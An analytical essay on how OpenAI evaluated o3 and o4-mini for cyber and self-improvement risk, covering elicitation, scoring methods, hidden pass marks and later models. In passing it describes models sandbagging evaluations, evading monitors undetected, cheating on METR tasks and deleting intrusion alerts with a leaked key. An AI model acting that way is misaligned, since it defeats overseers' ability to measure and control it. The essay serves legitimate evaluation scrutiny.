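Pretraining loss would have been almost useless for judging o3. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and the later stages of training. o3 dates from that period, so pretraining loss would not have shown its improvement over its predecessors or any help that AI gave in producing it.

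A capability index would have recorded that progress, but it could not have measured o3's effect on research before the release, because the effect appears only in later models, after researchers have used the model for some time. A faster rise in the index in April 2025 would also have been hard to attribute to AI's help with research, since it might have reflected the new training method behind reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

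Records of how staff used the models would have been quick and easy to collect. If researchers had handed over very few code changes entirely to o3, that would have been good evidence that it wasn't doing an engineer's job. It would have been weaker evidence that o3 did little to speed up research, since a researcher can get a lot of help from a model and still finish every change personally.

A randomised trial inside OpenAI would have added the most evidence. METR (2026) calls comparing researchers with and without AI the ideal approach, but warns that getting an accurate estimate this way is very difficult. A trial would probably have been easier in April 2025 than later, because fewer people refused to work without AI at that time. OpenAI could also have compared the results with its records from 2024, the threshold's baseline year, while those records were still recent.

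The trial would not have needed to be very large. METR's 246 tasks gave an interval of roughly 18 percentage points either side of the estimate. Four times as many tasks would have cut that to about 9 points, if they varied by a similar amount. A hundred researchers could have supplied them by recording about ten two-hour tasks each, all work OpenAI wanted done anyway.

Suppose such a trial had found that o3 reduced coding time by 19%, as in the worked example, plus or minus 9 percentage points. Researchers who spend 40% of their time coding would then have worked between about 1.04 and 1.13 times as fast overall because of faster coding. OpenAI would still have had to estimate how much the model helped with other work, but that result would have supported a below-High verdict much more directly than o3's 18% on PaperBench. If o3 had instead halved coding time, faster coding alone would have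 made these researchers 1.25 times as fast, and the low PaperBench score would have been a poor reason to dismiss that speed-up.

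## Could the models have done better than the tests showed?

OpenAI ruled o3 and o4-mini below High largely because of low scores, so the verdicts are only as reliable as its efforts to draw out the models' full abilities. Both models could probably have done better than their published results. OpenAI disclosed little about its test conditions, so it is hard to say how much better.

### The standard OpenAI set itself

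In its framework, OpenAI asks testers to use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds.

Testing should also reflect the access attackers will have. If OpenAI releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), outsiders can fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. OpenAI should therefore try fine-tuning such a model before releasing its weights. It did not release the weights of o3 or o4-mini. Goldman and Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

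The standard fits cybersecurity better than self-improvement. OpenAI's own staff would be the ones using a model to speed up its research, and they can train the model further and build any scaffold they like. OpenAI's reasoning about access therefore implies that the self-improvement tests should have had the most thorough elicitation, including fine-tuning on research tasks.

OpenAI treats even results that meet this standard as lower bounds, and says it will watch for better techniques and reassess its tests as needed.

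### What OpenAI did, and what it left out

OpenAI tested checkpoints and the launch candidates, and tried custom training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant". Its only example of custom training is the helpful-only version, and it doesn't report training either model specifically for hacking or research.

Refusals don't explain the models' failures in the online retailer scenario. OpenAI also tested helpful-only versions, which don't refuse, and the models failed either way unless they had solver code.

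OpenAI's account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge whether the models could have scored higher. It gives no limit on the time or tokens a model could use in each attempt, no comparison of o3's scores under different scaffolds, and no figures for how much each elicitation step added. Further work would probably have added little if the last round of improvements raised a score by one point, but OpenAI may have stopped too early if that round raised it by 15. OpenAI says better elicitation could "substantially increase" scores on both the capture-the-flag challenges and SWE-Lancer.

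### Twelve attempts or one?

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking challenges, often pass@1 for self-improvement tests, and the consensus of 32 answers for biology questions.

Twelve attempts may be too few for a hacking test, since real attackers can keep retrying. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind gave its models 10 to 50 attempts at each hacking challenge, depending on the set.

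OpenAI's reason for using single attempts on SWE-bench Verified is that a real engineer can't see the tests in advance.

Stein-Perlman objects that testing a model with single attempts understates its usefulness for research, because people often get many attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. His example is RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering problems that METR also gave to o3. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then recalculated it to allow multiple attempts and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the new figure as 0.73.

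The score on each problem is

(y − yₛ) / (yᵣ − yₛ),

where y is the model's result, yₛ is the result of a poor starting solution and yᵣ is the result of a good human-written one. A model that improves nothing scores 0, and one that matches the human solution scores 1.

Google DeepMind based the new figures on a hypothetical agent that had 32 hours for each problem, could split them into 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and kept its best result. The score rose almost fivefold although the model had not changed. Google DeepMind still placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its warning level for automated research. The company had set that level above human performance because RE-Bench problems are short and require little background knowledge.

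On one problem, *Gemini 2.5* uses the average score instead of the best, because the agent could not see its score and so could not have known which run was best. The same rule would support single attempts on SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's pull requests, where the tests are hidden. It would at least partly support several attempts on PaperBench, where a model can compare its results with those printed in the paper.

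When a test's answers are hidden, a model can also make several attempts, rate them itself and submit one, as Google's does on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI doesn't report trying this with o3 or o4-mini. It would have suited the self-improvement threshold, because a person who has to compare the attempts can easily use up the time the model saves. If checking one attempt takes a quarter as long as doing the work by hand, checking four takes as long as doing the work.

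*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* quotes another reason Anthropic once gave for allowing several attempts. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved to succeed much more often. This argument holds even if nobody can tell which attempt was right, since it concerns what the model could do after a little more improvement. It applies as much to research as to hacking.

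o3 scored 44% on OpenAI's pull requests. If it had a 44% chance of solving each one, it would solve about 90% of them at least once in four attempts. If it always solved the same 44%, more attempts would add nothing. o3 would probably be much easier to improve in the first case. OpenAI made four attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, so it could have shown which case was closer to the truth on that test without running anything more.

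### Browsing can push scores either way

Turning off browsing stops a model from looking up the answers to a public test, but the results probably understate what the model could do in practice, because hackers and engineers routinely use the web.

A test with unpublished answers avoids both problems. OpenAI had one in biology, a set of unreleased troubleshooting questions written with a partner. Browsing raised o3's score on it by 7% but made no difference to o4-mini's. The gain might be larger in hacking, where an attack can depend on a recently published flaw.

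The cyber range was probably uncontaminated too, because OpenAI built the networks itself, and both models failed the retailer scenario even with browsing.

### Why the confidence intervals are too narrow

Suppose a test has n problems with m attempts at each, and let p be the model's chance of success on a problem, which varies from one problem to another. The variance of the model's average score is

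E[p(1 − p)] / (nm) + Var(p) / n.

The first term is the variation between attempts at the same problem, and the second is the variation that comes from the choice of problems. OpenAI's resampling keeps the problems fixed, so it leaves out the second term.

A model that always solves 44 of 100 problems and never solves the other 56 would score 44% every time its attempts were resampled, so the interval would have no width. But on another 100 problems of the same kind, the model could easily score anywhere from 34% to 54%.

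If a model fails every attempt, as on the cyber range, the confidence intervals can also understate how much its results would vary across repeated attempts at the same problem. SWE-Lancer used only one attempt at each problem, so resampling can't estimate that variation.

The omission matters less for large tests than for small ones such as PaperBench. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 477 tasks, the choice of tasks adds an uncertainty of at most about four percentage points either side of o3's 71%.

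OpenAI's intervals are adequate for estimating how the models perform on these particular problems, but the verdicts concern hacking and research in general. Even a correct interval would describe only one set-up, not the score the model might have reached with a better scaffold.

### How long did the testers have?

Five days before the release, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays that some testers might have less than a week for o3, whereas testers of GPT-4 had up to six months. One person said some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into testing.

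The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI had run its fine-tuning tests for misuse only on older, less capable models, and a former employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints rather than the final versions. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no common standard requires fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

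Automation works well for running the tests but less well for elicitation, because much of elicitation consists of reading failed attempts, working out what went wrong and changing the set-up. With more time, a tester might have stopped the models from ignoring useful discoveries, a problem Irregular had noticed.

METR had more time to test the models than the press reports suggest. OpenAI says METR's work spanned 15 days, while The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes a three-week evaluation. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR used simple scaffolds on earlier checkpoints of the models, and OpenAI shared some of its internal results. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to its *Evaluation reports* list.

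Token limits probably did not hold o3 back in METR's tests. In the forum discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a reader pointed out that both OpenAI models could use 16 million tokens, compared with 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A METR employee replied that 2 million was meant to be enough and that a larger budget would probably not help much, but said this judgement might be out of date.

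METR also considered whether o3 was deliberately underperforming and saw no sign of it, though the model's outputs would not necessarily have revealed it.

After testing o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, in 2024, METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. Access had improved by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR describes how it used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and got OpenAI's answers to a new checklist. This made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

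### How much can a better set-up add?

Later tests of o3, including BountyBench, show how much the same model's scores can vary. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that o3's scores on a set of reasoning puzzles differed by 12 points between its low and medium reasoning settings. Epoch AI lists a lower SWE-bench Verified score than OpenAI does for a model that appears to be o3. Stein-Perlman gives an older example, in which METR got much better performance on RE-Bench from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Anthropic did.

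| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, repairing flaws in BountyBench | 35% | 90% | Scaffold |
| o3, finding and exploiting flaws in BountyBench | 0% | 12.5% | Scaffold |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 41% | 53% | Reasoning setting |
| Apparently o3, SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 71% | Tester's set-up |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, part of RE-Bench | 0.21 | 0.51 | Tester's set-up |

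Some of these comparisons are imperfect. OpenAI's 71% comes from a helpful-only version of o3, and Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. People are also more likely to point out a large gap than a small one, so the table can't be used to estimate a typical gain.

The gains were much smaller where the model was weakest. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, o3 scored no more than 3% at either setting. In BountyBench, the better scaffold added 55 points for repairing flaws but only 12.5 for finding and exploiting them. A better setup seems to help most when a model already has much of the ability a task requires.

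If the models could have done better than the tests showed, their failures in the retailer scenario are stronger evidence of their limits than o4-mini's near miss in the simpler scenario. The middling scores could have risen the most, including o3's 59% on professional capture-the-flag challenges and its 44% on pull requests. This leaves more doubt about the verdict on vulnerabilities than about the one on end-to-end operations.

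Google sets its alert threshold well below the capability level it considers dangerous, mainly to leave a margin for models it might develop before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model was still below the dangerous level, but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. OpenAI has disclosed no comparable margin, so outsiders can't tell whether scores ten points higher would have changed either verdict.

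## What score would have counted as High, and what did later models reveal?

OpenAI did not disclose what scores would have put o3 or o4-mini at High in either category. Its later system cards suggest that both models were well short of High in cybersecurity, and probably in self-improvement too, though the evidence there is less direct.

### The undisclosed pass marks

A verdict by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can depend almost entirely on the indicative thresholds OpenAI sets for its automated tests, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't contain any of these numbers.

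In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI says it compares the pass@12 score on capture-the-flag challenges with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework". The framework's only threshold for High is its one-sentence definition. OpenAI used the same measure for o3 and o4-mini.

The framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing a model. OpenAI may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety. The framework doesn't mention publishing pass marks.

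In June 2025, Stein-Perlman objected that readers could not tell what result would have changed OpenAI's mind. His clearest example was biology. o3 did so well on one of four tests that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI placed o3 just below High without explaining how it drew the line. The hacking scores were less alarming but raise the same problem. o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges, and readers can't tell whether 65% would have counted as High or whether even 95% would have fallen short.

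He also criticised Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic had given thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant, and he considered at least two of them absurd. To fully answer his objection, OpenAI would therefore have had to publish a threshold and explain why a model that scored below it was safe.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI chose a mark before it saw the scores. A company that expected 50% and got 59% might persuade itself that 65% had always been the right mark. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but preventing it is the main reason to set a mark in advance.

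### Are there good reasons to keep them secret?

One possible defence is that SAG weighs all the evidence, so no single score decides the verdict. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, it argued that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. This is true, but OpenAI offered it as a reason to add safeguards to a model that had not crossed a threshold. The argument supports caution about low scores and has little to do with whether readers should know what score would count as High.

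OpenAI's biology tests show that a company can publish its thresholds and still use judgement. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives a threshold for each of OpenAI's four tests for High. The scores below count refusals as successes, so that a cautious model doesn't appear less capable than it is.

| Biology test | Pass mark | Where the mark comes from | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
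| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Estimated 80th percentile of experts | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of experts | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of experts | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four. OpenAI treated it as High, while noting that two of the tests might be saturated and that laboratory studies could change its view. Readers can follow this reasoning and disagree with it. OpenAI could have set a threshold for hacking in the same way, by giving the challenges to professional security researchers and using the 80th percentile of their scores.

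The same table weakens the argument that pass marks are too sensitive to publish. If OpenAI can safely publish them for biological weapons, an attacker would probably learn little from the mark for a set of public hacking puzzles. The November 2025 card gives the 36.4% mark for biology but no number for hacking.

Keeping the pass mark from the public wouldn't stop developers from training a model to stay just below it, because the developers are OpenAI's own staff and could know the mark anyway. A more serious worry is that the model might learn the mark from its training data and deliberately fall short. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. METR saw no sign that o3 was underperforming, so this risk is a better reason for secrecy now than it was in April 2025.

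OpenAI could reduce the risk of gaming by giving its threshold scores to an outside tester beforehand and publishing them once it retires the test. It has since retired its capture-the-flag challenges, so gaming is no longer a reason to withhold the threshold it used in April 2025.

Even a public threshold can fail if the test is too imprecise. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, published in May 2026, proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's METR time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. The next month, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, well inside that interval, so the result could not have shown whether the model had passed the threshold.

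The interval was so wide partly because METR had discarded attempts in which the model cheated, leaving no data for several of the longest tasks. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge the model below Critical in self-improvement. This supports holistic judgement, though METR also told readers what it had measured and why it didn't trust the number.

### Three skills, and the one OpenAI didn't test in April

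In November 2025, OpenAI ruled GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High and explained its hacking tests more fully than it had for o3. It assigned a test to each of the three skills it had found to be behind past incidents of severe harm.

| Skill | Test in November 2025 | Test in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced, operationally relevant exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges, from the rebuilt set | Capture-the-flag challenges, from the older set |
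| Automating an attack from end to end | Cyber range with eight scenarios | Cyber range with two scenarios |
| Operating consistently | CVE-Bench | None |

OpenAI added CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on known flaws in web applications. It used 34 of the 40 tasks and made them harder by withholding the description of the flaw and the application's source code, so the model had to probe each application from the outside.

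OpenAI's own experts considered these flaws relatively straightforward. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit them nearly every time, so it reported the success rate of single attempts. It said this reliability matters because failed attempts cost money and a burst of them can alert defenders who watch for large-scale attacks.

The April tests did not measure consistency, and their scoring method, pass@12, hides it. OpenAI could have published the single-attempt success rate on the capture-the-flag challenges without running more tests.

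The missing test would probably have strengthened the below-High verdict, because o3 solved some of Irregular's challenges on only some of its attempts. This inconsistency matters less for the vulnerability route, where failures can go unnoticed.

OpenAI also listed the limits of each test. The cyber range lacks realism, and capture-the-flag challenges don't involve running a campaign, which might require fake identities or phishing messages. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws are generally less useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems. OpenAI concluded that excelling at all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

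"Sufficient" is easy to accept, but "necessary" is more doubtful, because OpenAI looked at incidents that had caused severe harm, whereas the High threshold is about removing limits on the number of attacks. Thousands of smaller attacks might together cause severe harm even if none were serious enough to appear in OpenAI's sample. SAG seems to have had a related concern, because it advised OpenAI to explore whether to look for cyber harm by routes other than the two in the framework. It also recommended harder hacking tests and faster investment in safeguards.

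### "Does not reach" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, was the first to treat a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High as a precaution because it had passed all the "canary thresholds", which are scores that serve as warnings.

OpenAI says a model that fails one of the tests "does not reach" High. If a model passes them all, OpenAI says only that it "cannot rule out" High, because the tests are easier than real attacks.

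Bayes' rule shows how different these two findings are. If H means that the model has High capability, then

P(H | pass) = P(pass | H) P(H) / [P(pass | H) P(H) + P(pass | not H) P(not H)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer initially thinks a model has a 20% chance of being High, and that 90% of High models would pass all the tests, as would 30% of the others. If the model passes them all, the chance that it is High rises to 43%, which is far too high to ignore but doesn't settle whether it is High. If it fails any, the chance falls to about 3%.

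The second figure depends on the assumption that High models nearly always pass every test. If half of them would fail at least one, perhaps because they are very good at finding flaws but poor at navigating networks, a model that failed would still have a 15% chance of being High. The April verdict has the same weakness because it depends on the same assumption.

The new wording would not by itself have changed the April verdict, since it applies to models that pass. It does show that OpenAI later acted on less proof. The framework already allowed this in April 2025, because it defined an indicative threshold as a sign that a model *may* have reached High.

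### How far was o3 from the first High model?

The February card narrows down one of the hidden marks. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model in the series, was not consistent enough for High. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed with 90%. If OpenAI used the same mark for both models and based its finding about GPT-5.2-Codex on this test, the mark was above 87% and no higher than 90%.

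OpenAI made three attempts at each of 34 tasks, or 102 in all, so the two models differed by only about three successes. The standard error of the difference could be as much as 4.5 percentage points, so chance could easily have put the models on opposite sides of the threshold. If OpenAI had published the threshold, readers could have seen how close GPT-5.2-Codex came to it.

The other marks are harder to infer. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges, so both must have passed that test if the mark stayed the same. On the cyber range, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8, so the range mark was no higher than 80%.

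In one scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex solved, a server was running a modified program. The model had to notice the modification, find a copy of the program, figure out how it worked and write an exploit. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI told them the exact memory addresses to use.

GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario in which software watched for intrusions and locked out an attacker who set off too many alerts. At first it avoided the lockout by deleting the alerts with a key it found in a log that OpenAI had mistakenly left exposed, but it could no longer do this after OpenAI fixed the mistake. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, so success against active defences was evidently not required for High.

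o3 and o4-mini solved neither of their two scenarios, both of which were much easier than these. On the scheme that OpenAI used a year later, they would have failed at least the range test, whatever the exact mark, and one failure was enough for a below-High verdict.

Irregular's results give a second, rougher comparison. The table shows its average success rates.

| Kind of challenge | o3 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex |
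|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 29% | 37% | 100% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 29% | 41% | 80% | 72% |
| Evasion | 51% | 43% | 53% | 53% |
| OpenAI's cyber verdict | Below High | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

Irregular changed its challenges and set-up over this period, so small differences in score mean little. But o3 was far behind the first High model at attacking networks and exploiting flaws. The table also shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of test. GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on every kind of challenge, yet OpenAI had not treated it as High. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in Irregular's separate test of long, multi-stage operations.

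### From High to Critical

By July 2026, OpenAI had replaced its capture-the-flag challenges again, this time with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three GPT-5.6 models exceeded the High threshold on the new set, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 96.7%. The text still doesn't give the threshold.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical largely because of a more direct test, in which the model searched for flaws in widely used, well-protected software over several days. The model found promising flaws and could partly exploit some of them, but did not produce a complete working attack.

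With its next model, Astra, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" Critical to a positive finding in less than four weeks, by which time it had a demonstration on real software.

OpenAI says its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a browser and standard research tools, but no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in real products, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

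A test of this kind, run on easier software, would also have avoided the problem of secret pass marks in April 2025. Nobody would have had to justify a pass mark, because a working exploit for an unknown flaw is significant in itself.

OpenAI retired both the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench in September 2026 because models had saturated them.

### The pass mark for self-improvement

OpenAI also did not say what score would have counted as High on any of the five self-improvement tests it gave o3 and o4-mini. It later replaced the tests with ones closer to its researchers' work, which give a better idea of what it was looking for.

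By February 2026, OpenAI used only two self-improvement tests, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Monorepo-Bench closely resembles the earlier pull-request test. OpenAI's engineers presumably do nearly all their coding in existing code, so this kind of test is closer to their job than tests based on interview puzzles or freelance web development.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests diagnosis rather than coding, using problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects. A model might have to explain a sudden drop in performance or a strange measurement from training, or find a subtle bug. None of the April tests measured this skill, which matters because a researcher who can't work out why an experiment failed may lose days.

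Both tests still had the model work alone, so neither measured how much it sped up researchers. OpenAI also later found that some problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A were impossible.

If 5 of the 20 problems had no solution, a perfect model would score 75%, and no model could reach a pass mark of 80%. OpenAI disclosed neither the number of impossible problems nor the pass mark, so outsiders can't check whether a model could have passed.

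Both tests fit OpenAI's shortened wording of the threshold better than the original. The February card already defined High as equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer", omitting the original's reference to impact, though OpenAI had not announced a change to the threshold.

GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs (78%) in the later research-debugging test. OpenAI counted this as below High, so a model would have needed to fix at least 33 to reach the new mark.

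A model that falls just short of that could still help a lot. Suppose a model fixes 78% of bugs, researchers fix the rest by hand, and describing each bug and checking the model's fix takes a fifth of the time needed to solve it by hand. Debugging would then take about 42% as long as before. Whether this equals the impact of an engineer for every researcher depends on how much of their time researchers spend debugging, which the test doesn't measure.

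OpenAI's decision to place GPT-5.6 Sol below High raises the same doubt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, for another model in its family. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. One project doesn't show that a model can do an engineer's whole job, and the researcher's instructions covered the training settings, the choice of chips and how to check the run. But the project is hard to reconcile with the idea that Sol gave researchers less help than a mid-career engineer would.

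If OpenAI's later verdicts were right, so was its verdict on o3 and o4-mini, because o3 could hardly have been High if Sol was not. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon is extremely uncertain, but even the bottom of the range, 13 hours, is almost nine times its estimate of 1 hour 30 minutes for o3.

But this argument is only as reliable as the later verdicts, which OpenAI also reached using undisclosed cutoff scores. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. If OpenAI consistently set the cutoff too high, comparing o3 with later models would not reveal the mistake.

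The first released model that OpenAI rated High in self-improvement was GPT-6.2 Astra, 19 months after o3. When OpenAI announced that it planned to revise the framework, it said the new version would bring together its safeguards for training and release and better reflect what future models can do. It didn't say whether it would publish the pass marks.
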